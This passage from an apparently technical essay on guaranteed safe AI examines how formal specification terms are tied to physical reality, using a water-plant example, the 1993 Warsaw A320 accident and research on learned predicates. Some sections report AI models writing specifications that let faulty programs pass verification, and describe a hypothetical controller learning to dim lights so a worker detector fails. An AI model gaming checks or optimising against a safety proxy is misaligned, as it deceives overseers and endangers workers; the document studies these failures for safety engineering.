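Jackson then imagines a customer who also wants the machine to cancel a passenger's floor request if that passenger leaves the lift before reaching the floor. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but no machine can satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment. Suppose Ana and Ben get in, Ana presses the button for the fifth floor, and one of them gets out at the third. The machine should cancel the request if Ana left and keep it if Ben did, but it receives the same signals either way. The two cases are observationally equivalent, so better software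 or a longer proof would not help. The customer would have to change the environment, perhaps by adding cameras that recognise passengers.

### E, S ⊢ R

Jackson summarises the method in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

R is the *requirement*, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. E is the set of *environment assertions*, which hold whatever the machine does. S is the machine's *specification*, a condition on shared phenomena alone. The symbol ⊢ means R follows logically from E and S. For the lift, R is that the car stops at the requested floor, E includes the four facts, and S is the routine for the motor.

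Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not the statement "if E and S, then R". Unless that statement were true by logic alone, it would be another claim about the environment and would belong in E, where people could check it. He also requires E to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. This is hard where people change their habits in response. For example, drivers might learn to bully self-driving cars.

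Each part has a rough counterpart in GS AI.

| Jackson and Zave | GS AI | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| R, the requirement | Safety specification ψ | Chlorine at the tap stays below 4 mg/L |
| E, the environment assertions | World model m, with its starting state | How chlorine flows, decays and affects the analyser |
| S, the machine's specification | A condition on the policy π, stated in actions and observations | Limits on dosing for each flow reading |
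| ⊢, the entailment | Verifier V_ψ | A proof about tap water in the model |
| Shared phenomena | Actions and observations | Pump commands and analyser readings |
| Designations | None in the definition | Where and how to take a sample at a tap |

Jackson's terms are easy to confuse with those of GS AI. His "specification" constrains the machine, while the "safety specification" of GS AI corresponds to his "requirement". His S is also unrelated to the set of states called S in Definition B.1. A GS AI verifier may return a range of probabilities, whereas Jackson uses strict entailment.

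The last row of the table matters most for binding. GS AI could adopt designations with little effort, as a document that accompanies the world model.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Engineers often can't directly measure the property they care about, so they measure a proxy instead. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993, its proxy for "on the runway" failed.

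The aircraft had ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift and put weight on the wheels, and thrust reversers turn engine thrust against the direction of travel. Both are dangerous in flight, so the design locked them until the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for unlocking them. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears each carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed, whatever the wheel speed. The crew could not override either lock.

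The crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because of reports of windshear. They had a strong tailwind and banked right against the crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilots believed both gears were down. They tried the wheel brakes and set the reverser levers to full, but the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. Once the left gear registered, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully and the reversers took five to reach full power. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

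In Jackson's terms, the design relied on an assertion in E that the aircraft is on the runway if and only if the sensors meet the stated conditions. Spoilers and reversers are kept from deploying in the air because the aircraft must be on the runway whenever the sensors meet those conditions, and nothing in the accident contradicts that part of the assertion. But a landing crew also needs the sensors to meet the conditions whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and for nine seconds they did not. A proof that the software obeyed its locking rules would have held throughout, since the commission found the aircraft serviceable and the locks worked as specified. Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* claims more generally that most failures of computer-based systems probably have causes other than a program breaking its formal specification.

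It is hard to say whether the aircraft was really "on the runway" during those nine seconds. The right gear was down, the nose gear followed three seconds later, and the commission describes a very light touch on the left, without enough compression. The recorded time of the left touchdown doesn't settle the question, because it marks when the shock absorber closed a switch, the same proxy for ground contact that the locks relied on.

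Van Lamsweerde, crediting Jackson, gives a simpler version of the story in which the designers assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. In this version, the assumption failed because the plane aquaplaned, meaning its tyres slid on a film of water. The commission found that the plane did aquaplane, probably from the start of the landing run. But the reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone, so aquaplaning can't explain why the reversers stayed locked.

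The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the windshear warnings and found that they could still have abandoned the landing. It described the design of the locks as something that also affected their actions. It estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. The aircraft had covered 755 metres between the two recorded touchdowns, so earlier braking might well have made a difference, although the wings were still carrying part of the weight. The commission asked Airbus to consider letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the sensor conditions had not been met.

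### What a designation can do

Jackson connects a missing designation with an older accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Jackson says that a clear designation of "valve shut" would have made the mistake harder to make. He may be claiming too much, since the designers could have known exactly what "shut" meant and still have accepted the current as a good enough sign of it. But a written designation would at least have given a reviewer something to check the wiring diagram against.

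People can apply a designation, and they can also dispute it. A possible one for the water plant is:

TapChlorine(h, c, t) ≈ at time t, cold water from the kitchen tap of house h, after running for one minute, contains c mg of free chlorine per litre

An inspector can take a test kit to any house and check whether the rule is met. The rule also makes clear that an analyser on the outlet pipe measures something else.

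According to Jackson, when such rules are missing, readers guess what a term means from the assertions that use it. If an assertion then looks false, they change their guess rather than question the assertion, and they notice a problem only when no believable meaning remains. This is an everyday form of Putnam's argument, in which readers unintentionally reinterpret terms to keep the assertions true.

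When terms have a clear meaning, engineers can also look for counterexamples before an accident reveals one. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each doubtful assertion and searching for conditions that would make the negation true. He applies this to a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver must have pressed the accelerator. The air conditioning also makes the engine speed up on a hot day, so the handbrake could release when the driver does not want to move.

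But designations leave hard cases. The rule for tap water doesn't cover the drinking fountain in the school yard, and a kitchen with a filter under the sink could pass while the neighbours' water failed. Jackson accepts that no recognition rule is perfect, but says a rule has to be good enough for the system's purpose and working life. The rule "b is a bird" may do for a children's zoo but not for research on evolution.

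Jackson notes that the meanings of words like "sale" and "payment" also vary between speakers, and even for one speaker over time. If the plant switched to chloramine, a different disinfectant, a rule about free chlorine would miss most of the disinfectant in the water, even though the name "TapChlorine" would still seem right.

No verifier can check a designation against the world, because one side of it is ordinary English. A designation also doesn't establish that the assertions in E are true. The rule for tap chlorine can be perfectly clear while the probe is stuck. How often sensors err is a separate empirical question.

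### When an AI drafts the model

Jackson assumed that the people writing the formulas knew what the terms stood for or could ask someone who did. Much of the work on GS AI, including ARIA's programme, aims to have AI systems do a large part of the writing. An AI system can write a designation as easily as a formula, but the designation is of little use until someone has checked it against the plant.

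Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, expect AI models to propose world models, turn expert knowledge into predicates and spot missing assumptions, but would not trust them to validate the results. They want people and tools to check drafts for syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, traceability to the requirements and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. Only the last check compares the draft with the physical system, and even that check would pass a model that matched readings from a stuck probe. The paper is a position paper and reports no measurements.

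Most existing measurements concern software and mathematics. AI systems have become much better at the syntax of formal languages. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now long out of date, never produced a model that compiled on the first attempt, so the researchers corrected the models by hand. It also describes a study in which GPT-5 did well at producing correct syntax from written plans.

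Success still varies a lot with the specification language. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), which tested a language for describing how systems change step by step, at most 26.6 per cent of attempts were valid and only 8.6 per cent were correct in meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

Some errors in what a specification means become apparent during verification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives the example of a program that must return the longest string in a list. The AI-written specification compiled, but it included a condition on list positions that cannot be met if the longest string appears twice. A correct program would therefore fail verification, which would lead someone to investigate.

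Specifications that demand too little are more dangerous. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set pairs requirements with formal versions, some of which contain deliberate errors. All 182 faulty specifications in Dafny, one of the test set's languages, passed verification. The paper also cites a 2025 audit in which the makers of a benchmark for verified programs read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the task.

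To catch such errors, Amster and colleagues have one AI model translate the formal text back into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model then compares the two English texts. This raised the average accuracy on faithful and faulty cases from 80–84 per cent to 88–93 per cent, depending on the language. When the translating model could see the requirement, the method caught fewer faults, probably because the translation reflected the requirement rather than the formal text. The strongest judge they tried scored 91–95 per cent with a single direct question, so better models may need the method less. Because the method only compares texts, it cannot detect that the cable runs to the outlet pipe if both the requirement and the formula mention "chlorine at the tap".

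An AI system may also take a term's meaning from the wrong source. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three AI models a written requirement and a C program, and asked for a specification to check the program against the requirement. In 903 cases the program was faulty, but the models were not told this. A faithful specification should make verification of a faulty program fail, but each model produced one for only about a quarter of these programs. The faulty program passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, and in 111 of those the specification had followed the code's mistaken behaviour instead of the requirement.

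The true success rate may be somewhat higher than a quarter, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and their automatic test couldn't classify many of the more complex specifications. Letting the models revise their work raised the overall rate only to 29 per cent, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after revising. When a program is faulty, feedback from the verifier can lead a model to change the specification to fit the fault.

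Something similar could easily happen at the water plant. An AI system that drafts the world model from the control software and old logs will find that "tap_chlorine" holds the outlet analyser's reading. It may then define the term as that reading, which would carry the existing mistake into the new proof.

Textbook knowledge can mislead a drafter too. In *SysMoBench* (2025), AI models wrote formal models of real software systems, and sometimes imitated classic examples from their training data while omitting details particular to the system they were modeling. The formal models still reproduced known bugs in five systems. A follow-up, *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), compares such models with recordings of the running software, and treats agreement with those recordings as a better test than correct syntax. This agreement is strong evidence for software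 because the recording can include the states that the terms refer to, whereas a recording of the water plant includes only what its sensors reported.

At least for physical terms, the designations therefore need a human owner who can inspect what they refer to. Jackson's preference for few ground terms makes this more feasible. A world model of the plant might have thousands of variables but only forty ground terms, and the plant's staff could check forty recognition rules even if they could never audit the whole model. They could also borrow a precaution from back-translation, where the translator works without seeing the original. A technician who has not read the designation for "TapChlorine" could start at the variable, follow the cable and write down what is at the other end.

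## Physical terms: sensors and learned predicates

The numbers for "tap_chlorine" come from an instrument, and people have to establish that those numbers are concentrations of chlorine.

### From a weighed powder to an inequality

They do this by calibration. A technician puts the probe in a solution of known strength, notes the reading, and corrects the instrument or records its error. Someone must also have established the solution's strength. Chlorine solutions weaken in storage, so laboratories often use potassium permanganate, a weighed amount of which turns the test reagent the same colour as a known amount of chlorine. The balance used to weigh it has in turn been checked against standard weights. Specialists in measurement call a documented chain of comparisons like this *traceability*, and each link adds some uncertainty to the final figure.

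Calibration would have exposed the stuck probe. The engineers could not distinguish it from a working one as long as they had only its readings from the pipe, but in a beaker of strong solution it would still have read "low". The test works because the technician knows what is in the beaker without relying on the probe.

The result can enter a proof as an inequality. Let c be the true concentration at the probe and r the reading, and suppose calibration supports the claim that they never differ by more than 0.2 mg/L. The controller stops dosing at the first reading of 3.6 or more. Between one reading and the moment the pump has responded to the next, c can rise by at most 0.1. Then c stays below 3.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.9 mg/L, under the limit of 4. In the terms of Definition B.1, the world model allows every distribution over readings between c − 0.2 and c + 0.2, and the proof has to hold for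 all of them, so it doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed inside that range.

The bound holds only under certain conditions. If the error is up to 0.1 on the day of calibration and grows by up to 0.02 a week, the proof holds for only five weeks. The bound also depends on acidity, because common chlorine probes respond mainly to hypochlorous acid, one of the two main forms that free chlorine takes in water. About three quarters of the free chlorine is in that form at pH 7, but only about a quarter at pH 8. A probe calibrated at pH 7, with no correction for acidity, would show about a third of the true level at pH 8, and the controller would add more chlorine. The reading always tracked hypochlorous acid rather than all free chlorine, but the difference didn't matter while the pH stayed constant.

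The inequality also applies only to the water at the probe. Proving anything about the water at the tap still requires the model's description of flow and decay.

### Terms with no instrument

There is no reference standard for calibrating a sensor to detect a "worker in the enclosure". With a designation that counts any part of a living person's body, a colleague at the door can decide whether the term applies, but a camera delivers only pixels. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, write that a goal like "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while single pixels have no meaning that a formal rule could use. They propose a layer in between, such as a scene graph, which lists the objects in view and the relations between them. A verifier can reason about a scene graph, but the pixels must still be turned into an entry labelled "person",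 usually by a neural network.

A *learned predicate* is a predicate that a trained model evaluates as true or false. Learned predicates are the neural part of Level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' specification scale. At that level, formal logic handles words like "never" and "unless", so a verifier can rule out mistakes in the logic, and only terms such as "worker" depend on training. At Level 2, the AI interprets the logical words too.

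Suppose the enclosure holds a large pump, and the rule is "never start the pump when a worker is detected". Let W(x) be the network's true-or-false output for a camera image x. The verifier can treat W as an arbitrary function and prove that the control software never sends the start command while W(x) is true. This proof is valid even if W detects something other than workers.

Designers can put the network in the specification or in the world model. If "worker" in the specification means that W(x) is true, then starting the pump on a worker whom the camera missed does not violate the specification. This repeats the mistake of defining a worker's presence by badge readings. Designers can instead let "worker" stand for a designated state of the enclosure and treat the network as an instrument in the world model, with a measured error rate. The verifier can then no longer return a probability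 of 1, but the probability it returns is about people rather than the network's output. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend specifying safety for a whole system. Engineers can formalise safety for a self-driving car even if they can't formally define correctness for its object detector.

### One violation a year

Some invented figures show how much depends on the error rate. The plant starts the pump 5,000 times a year, a worker is in the enclosure at 2 per cent of those starts, and the detector misses 1 per cent of workers. The software obeys its proved rule perfectly. The expected number of starts with a worker inside is

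5,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1 a year.

If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such start in a year is about 63 per cent.

Adding a second detector with the same miss rate helps a great deal if the two fail independently. Both then miss the same worker one time in 10,000, and the expected number falls to 0.01 a year. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as steam in the enclosure, both miss at least one worker in 1,000, and the expected number is about 0.1 a year. A third detector with the same weakness would barely lower that figure. A pressure mat on the floor might lower it more, because steam doesn't affect it.

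Testing cannot easily show which case applies. If at least one of two detectors catches the worker in each of n cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the plant would need 30,000 cases with a worker present and no joint miss. A worker is present only 100 times a year, so the test would take 300 years. Staged photographs are quicker to collect, but then someone has to argue that actors in a studio resemble workers in the enclosure.

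The 1 per cent figure also assumes that nothing is selecting for conditions in which the detector makes mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track a concept like "harm" well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. Suppose a learning controller earns reward for water pumped and also controls the lights. If the detector misses more people in the dark, pump starts will succeed more often with the lights off, and training will favour dimming them even though the proved rule would still hold.

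### Concepts that satisfy every rule

So far the detector has learned from images in which people had marked the workers. Such labels are expensive, and for many concepts they hardly exist. One alternative is to train the detector partly with written rules. In *neuro-symbolic* AI, a neural network turns an image into concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a logical layer applies a rule to those concepts to produce an answer such as "stop". Developers often train the system on the answers alone, without labels for whether each image contains a pedestrian.

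*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first thorough analysis of how this can fail. In a *reasoning shortcut*, a network obeys the rules and gets the answers right, but its concepts mean something unintended. For example, if the rule is that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that mistakes each for the other will still stop whenever it should. But if someone reused its concepts in an ambulance, with an added rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

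Let g be the true concepts in a scene, β the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and α the map from the true concepts to the learned ones. Any α fits the training answers if β(α(g)) = β(g) in every training example. The intended α leaves every concept unchanged, and every other α that fits is a shortcut. This resembles the renaming argument, except that here an ordinary training run can actually produce the wrong labels.

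*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with handwritten digits. A network receives images of a 4 and a 5 with their sum, 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with their sum, 5. It could classify the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leave only the correct classification.

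More data does not always help. In one of the 2023 experiments, networks had to determine whether three binary inputs contained an odd or even number of ones, and the training data included all eight combinations. Changing any two inputs leaves the answer the same. The researchers trained 30 nearly perfect models with each of three methods. All 90 learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers forced the models to process each input separately.

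The experiment most relevant to safety used real dashcam images. The system had to choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) through 21 yes-or-no concepts, under rules such as "if the road is clear, there is no obstacle". The researchers used a method that is guaranteed to obey the rules, and averaged the results over ten runs. Scores are F1, which combines the share of true cases the system finds with the share of its detections that are correct; 100 is perfect.

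| What the training used | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a reward for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, labelled concepts and the reward for variety | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The system learned poor concepts even though it could not break the rules. The images were difficult, which explains part of the shortfall, since a network trained only on concept labels reached 60.3. But anyone choosing among these systems by their driving decisions would have rejected the two with better concepts.

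*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always answering "not P". A detector that learned mainly from the rule "if there is a worker, the pump is off" could satisfy it by never detecting a worker.

These results are a direct problem for Level 4 specifications. Researchers already verify networks against properties such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian", and they take the meaning of "pedestrian" from another trained network. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that if that other network has learned a shortcut, the verified property is not the one people intended.

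Developers can sometimes find out in advance whether the rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no question of whether the rules allow exactly one way to assign the concepts. It traces shortcuts to symmetries, such as two concepts that can be swapped without breaking a rule. Developers can also train several networks that all give the right answers and compare their concepts. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. If the networks disagree on a concept, the rules and answers don't determine it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all of the networks may have found the same shortcut.

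Remedies for shortcuts work well on digits but less well on driving data. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. They tried giving concept labels for some of the digits, rewarding variety, and penalizing the loss of information about the image. With one common method, each remedy alone left the concept score near zero, but all three together raised it to 96. With another method, no combination scored above 62. In a separate test, adding a second task raised the concept score from 0, for a network that learned only sums, to 99.8, for one that learned sums and products together. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten kinds of remedy. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving data, including concept labels, and none removed every shortcut there.

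The promising remedy that takes the least effort is to show the network a few labelled examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reports that one labelled image of each digit is enough to choose between the digit assignments that fit the sums equally well. The method assumes that the network represents images of the same concept similarly, which is plausible for a handwritten 7 but less so for "obstacle". Like a designation, the labelled image ties a term to what it refers to, but it does so with an example instead of a description, and a person who can recognise a 7 has to choose it.

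A plant that buys an ordinary person detector, trained on thousands of labelled examples of people, avoids most of this problem. Shortcuts are a bigger concern when an AI system forms its own intermediate concepts, or when the only labels are outcomes such as "accident" and "no accident".

### Reference images and a threshold

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds predicates directly from examples. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, ideally so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer supplies reference images of, for example, an empty gripper. The predicate "not holding" is true of a new image if its embedding lies within a distance ε of the nearest reference embedding. In one example, ε is 0.409, and four successive images lie at distances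 of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The predicate is true of the first three and false of the fourth, in which the gripper has grasped the object. Embedding Temporal Logic combines such predicates with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

Everything depends on ε, and the paper sets it from recorded runs in which the truth is known. One method picks the value with the best F1. The other, *conformal calibration*, guards against missed detections:

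1. For each recorded run, take the images in which the predicate is really true and note the largest distance among them. A smaller threshold would miss at least one of these images.
2. Sort these largest distances, one for each of the n runs.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, and set ε to the k-th smallest distance, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 40 runs and an α of 0.1, ε is the 37th smallest distance. By the theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that, in a new run, the predicate will be true of every image it should be true of. This holds however the embedding network works, but only if the new run is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which means roughly that it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them.

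In a simulated driving task, F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was between 0.80 and 0.85 for predicates such as "has reached the goal". Conformal calibration of the "has reached the goal" predicate raised the share of true cases found from 0.83 to 0.93, but lowered the share of detections that were right from 0.87 to 0.79. On simulated robot arms, the average F1 was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the best rival method. On recordings of real robots doing five tasks, it was 0.813, and the monitor got the order of events right in four of the five.

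Kapoor and colleagues' real-robot recordings had no labels for "holding", so they counted the robot as holding an object whenever its gripper was more than half closed. A gripper that had closed on nothing would also have counted. The real-robot score therefore measures agreement with a second proxy, although probably a fairly good one.

The term's link to physical reality depends here on the reference images, the labelled runs and the embedding network's measure of similarity. If the network places a crouching worker close to a coat on a hook, no threshold will separate them, and the paper lists this dependence on the network as one of its main limitations. New uniforms or a replacement camera would break exchangeability, and the guarantee would no longer hold even though the formula had not changed. An α of 0.1 allows a missed image in one run out of ten. For an α of 0.01, the plant would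 need at least 99 labelled runs with a worker present, and for an α of 0.0001 it would need at least 9,999.

### Latent variables that obey a physical law

A learned world model uses latent variables to predict its next observations, but ordinary training does not give these variables physical meanings. Some researchers try to add physical meaning by reserving certain variables for quantities such as position or speed and requiring those variables to obey known equations.

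A known equation can narrow down what a network's output measures. Suppose a network analyses light that has passed through the water and outputs a number z, which the designers want to be the chlorine concentration c. Between doses, chlorine decays at a rate proportional to its concentration, so dc/dt = −kc. The designers therefore train the network so that dz/dt = −kz. If z depends smoothly on c and on nothing else, the only solutions are z = ac, where a is a constant, so only the scale is left to determine. The designers can set it with a known dose, because adding 1 mg/L must raise z by 1.

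The physical law and the known dose tie z to the chlorine concentration c, so an error in the law can change what z stands for. Suppose the designers use the summer value of the decay rate k but collect their training data in January, when chlorine decays half as fast. The only solutions are then z = ac². If a technician sets the scale a with a sample at 1 mg/L, the network will report 4 when the true level is 2, and 9 when it is 3. Testing more samples of known concentration would reveal the error.

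The argument also relies on the assumption that z depends only on c. A by-product whose level rises and falls with the chlorine could satisfy the same equation and respond to the same doses. The network might be tracking the by-product instead, and nobody would notice until the two levels stopped changing together.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes keeping a running estimate of how far a learned model's behaviour differs from the real environment's. The paper calls a model's abstraction a continuously maintained "contract" with the environment. In its example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Given a measure of how little data covered the shortcut, a verifier could refuse to certify the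 route. Existing estimates of this kind are cautious and often assume that the data stays the same. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a new method. Better estimates would help with fidelity more than with binding because, as with the renamed states, an estimate based on predicted observations could not reveal that two names had been swapped.

### Asking a language model

The most flexible option is to leave the basic terms in ordinary language and have a language model judge whether they apply. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives "busy intersection" and "rotten food" as examples of terms that a rule for a car or a cooking agent might need. It describes some tools that prompt a language model to judge a record of what happened, and others that have the model write a short program that returns true or false. Engineers can read the program and rerun it with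 the same result, but a prompted model may better handle cases nobody foresaw.

The water plant's operator could give the model the designation itself, so that the inspector at the door and the model would both use the same sentence. If the operator decided that an arm through the hatch shouldn't count, someone could edit the sentence instead of collecting new images.

The link between the specification's terms and physical reality depends on the wording of the prompt and on how people used words like "person" and "inside" in the model's training data. Both can fail. Staff may use "enclosure" to include the fenced yard, a meaning that neither the prompt nor the training data indicates. The supplier may also replace the model, and the new one may give different verdicts on the same sentence even though the specification hasn't changed.

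The record that the model judges can also mislead it. Barke and Murali point out that one run can produce several event logs, depending on how someone summarises it. Suppose a rule forbids any agent from acquiring a resource again until somebody has released it, and an agent lends a resource to a sub-agent. One log may show the release before the sub-agent starts, and another may show it after the sub-agent finishes. The run can therefore satisfy the rule in one log and break it in the other. At the plant, a worker might hold the door open for a colleague. A log with one entry per door opening would show one person going in, so even a perfect reader of that log would miss the second.

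Barke and Murali also think that researchers lack a formal account of how such predicates relate to one another. "A worker is in the enclosure" implies "the enclosure is occupied", but a model that evaluates the two sentences separately may label the first true and the second false. Checking for such contradictions would catch some errors but not all, because networks with reasoning shortcuts satisfy every stated relation between their concepts.

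There is little evidence on how well language models judge physical predicates. Kapoor and colleagues used one, Qwen2-VL-2B, as a baseline on their real-robot recordings. It reached an F1 of 0.390, compared with 0.813 for their own method. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do. A plant that wanted to rely on a newer model would have to measure how often that model missed a worker in the plant's enclosure, using the same 100 cases a year.

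## Models that allow more than can happen

With only 100 cases a year, the plant will never know exactly how often its detector misses a worker. Proponents of GS AI argue that it doesn't need to know. Their main proposal is a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If a verifier proves that none of the behaviours the model allows are dangerous, then the real system is safe too, even though the model doesn't predict which of them will occur.

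Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GS AI paper, defended the approach in 2025 with the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be less than 50. The prediction is correct whether the real temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Ammann distinguishes soundness, where everything the model asserts is true, from completeness, where everything true follows from the model. A safety guarantee needs soundness but not completeness. The proof for the calibrated chlorine probe used the same approach by allowing any error up to 0.2 mg/L.

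A model can work very well without being sound. Ammann also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. That was good enough to beat most people, but nobody certified how large the error could be. The robot can do without a certified bound because it can play the next point after missing a shot. Dalrymple and colleagues set a stricter standard in their definition of GS AI. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them conservatively.

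### One proof for every decay rate

In the water plant, the engineers estimated the decay of chlorine in summer and were wrong in January. Suppose that each hour a fraction d of the chlorine at the tap survives and dosing adds u mg/L, so that the level changes from c to

c′ = d·c + u.

In summer d is 0.8. The engineers want to keep the level at or below 3 mg/L, which leaves a margin below the limit of 4. If c is at most 3 now, it will be at most 0.8 × 3 + u in an hour, so a steady dose of 0.6 keeps it at or below 3 as long as d stays at 0.8. In January d is 0.95, and the same dose takes the level from 3 to 3.45, 3.88 and 4.28 over three hours.

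*Nondeterminism* means leaving open which of several behaviours occurs, without giving them probabilities. A nondeterministic model of the plant could let d take any value from 0.8 to 0.95, and a different one every hour. The highest level that can follow from 3 is now 0.95 × 3 + u, which equals 3 if u is 0.15. So with a dose of 0.15, a level that starts at 3 or less never exceeds 3. This holds for every sequence of decay rates in the range, including those caused by a cold night in July, and the engineers don't need to know how likely any of them is.

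The drawback is that the dose is usually lower than it could safely be. In steady summer weather the level settles at 0.75 mg/L, where the original model would have allowed 3 mg/L. If the town needs at least 0.2 mg/L for disinfection, the tradeoff is worthwhile because the lower level is still enough.

Control engineers call the set of values a model allows at a given moment its *reachable set*. Proving safety means checking that no reachable set overlaps an unsafe region, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains. For the proof to apply to the real system, the model must be *reachset-conformant*: at every step, its reachable set must contain every output the real system can produce. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring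 safety properties.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks this condition as the weakest of three ways in which an abstraction can conform to a real system, and attributes its popularity to a good balance between the guarantees it provides and the computation it requires. Engineers can also combine conformant models of the parts into a conformant model of the whole. The plant could model its pump, pipes and probe separately, which would make the work more manageable. But the allowances for each part may add up to a very loose model of the tap.

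### Sets of probabilities

Some dangers, such as a valve failing, are always possible, and a model that allows them without limiting their probability can't support a guarantee. For such cases the modeller can use the sets of probability distributions in Definition B.1.

Suppose the level at the tap is "normal", "high" or "over the limit". Each hour, a normal level becomes high with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003. When the level is high, the controller fails to bring it down with a probability between 0 and 0.1, and the level then goes over the limit. The chance of going from normal to high to over the limit in any two consecutive hours is at most 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003. A day that starts at normal has 23 pairs of consecutive hours, so the chance of exceeding the limit that day is at most 23 × 0.0003 = 0.0069. The guarantee of about 99.3 per cent that the level stays within the limit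 holds for any probabilities in the two ranges, even if they change from hour to hour.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build models of this kind from data. In their systems, a neural network estimates the state from camera images, and a known controller acts on the estimate. The researchers use recorded runs to measure how often the estimates are wrong in each region. They then compute confidence intervals for these frequencies and use the intervals as the model's probability ranges.

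They call an abstraction sound if the set of distributions it allows includes the real system's distribution of behaviour, described in the abstraction's simplified states. A finite number of runs can't establish this, so they use a *statistically sound* abstraction, which contains the real distribution with a probability of at least 1 − α over the possible sets of training data. A verifier then proves that, for every distribution in the set, the chance of a violation is at most β. The guarantee therefore combines confidence in the model with a bound on failure within it. For a new environment, they use fresh runs to calculate the probability that it still falls within the old model.

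They tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. Their check reliably distinguished the original conditions from changed ones. But each recorded run must include the true states alongside the network's estimates. A simulator already has the true states, whereas at the water plant somebody would have to look inside the enclosure. The method takes the binding of its terms as given and measures errors relative to it.

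A set of distributions can also account for not knowing whether failures are independent. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) check software agents against security policies whose terms depend on fallible detectors, such as one for personal information. Their method calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and this limit holds however the detectors' errors are correlated.

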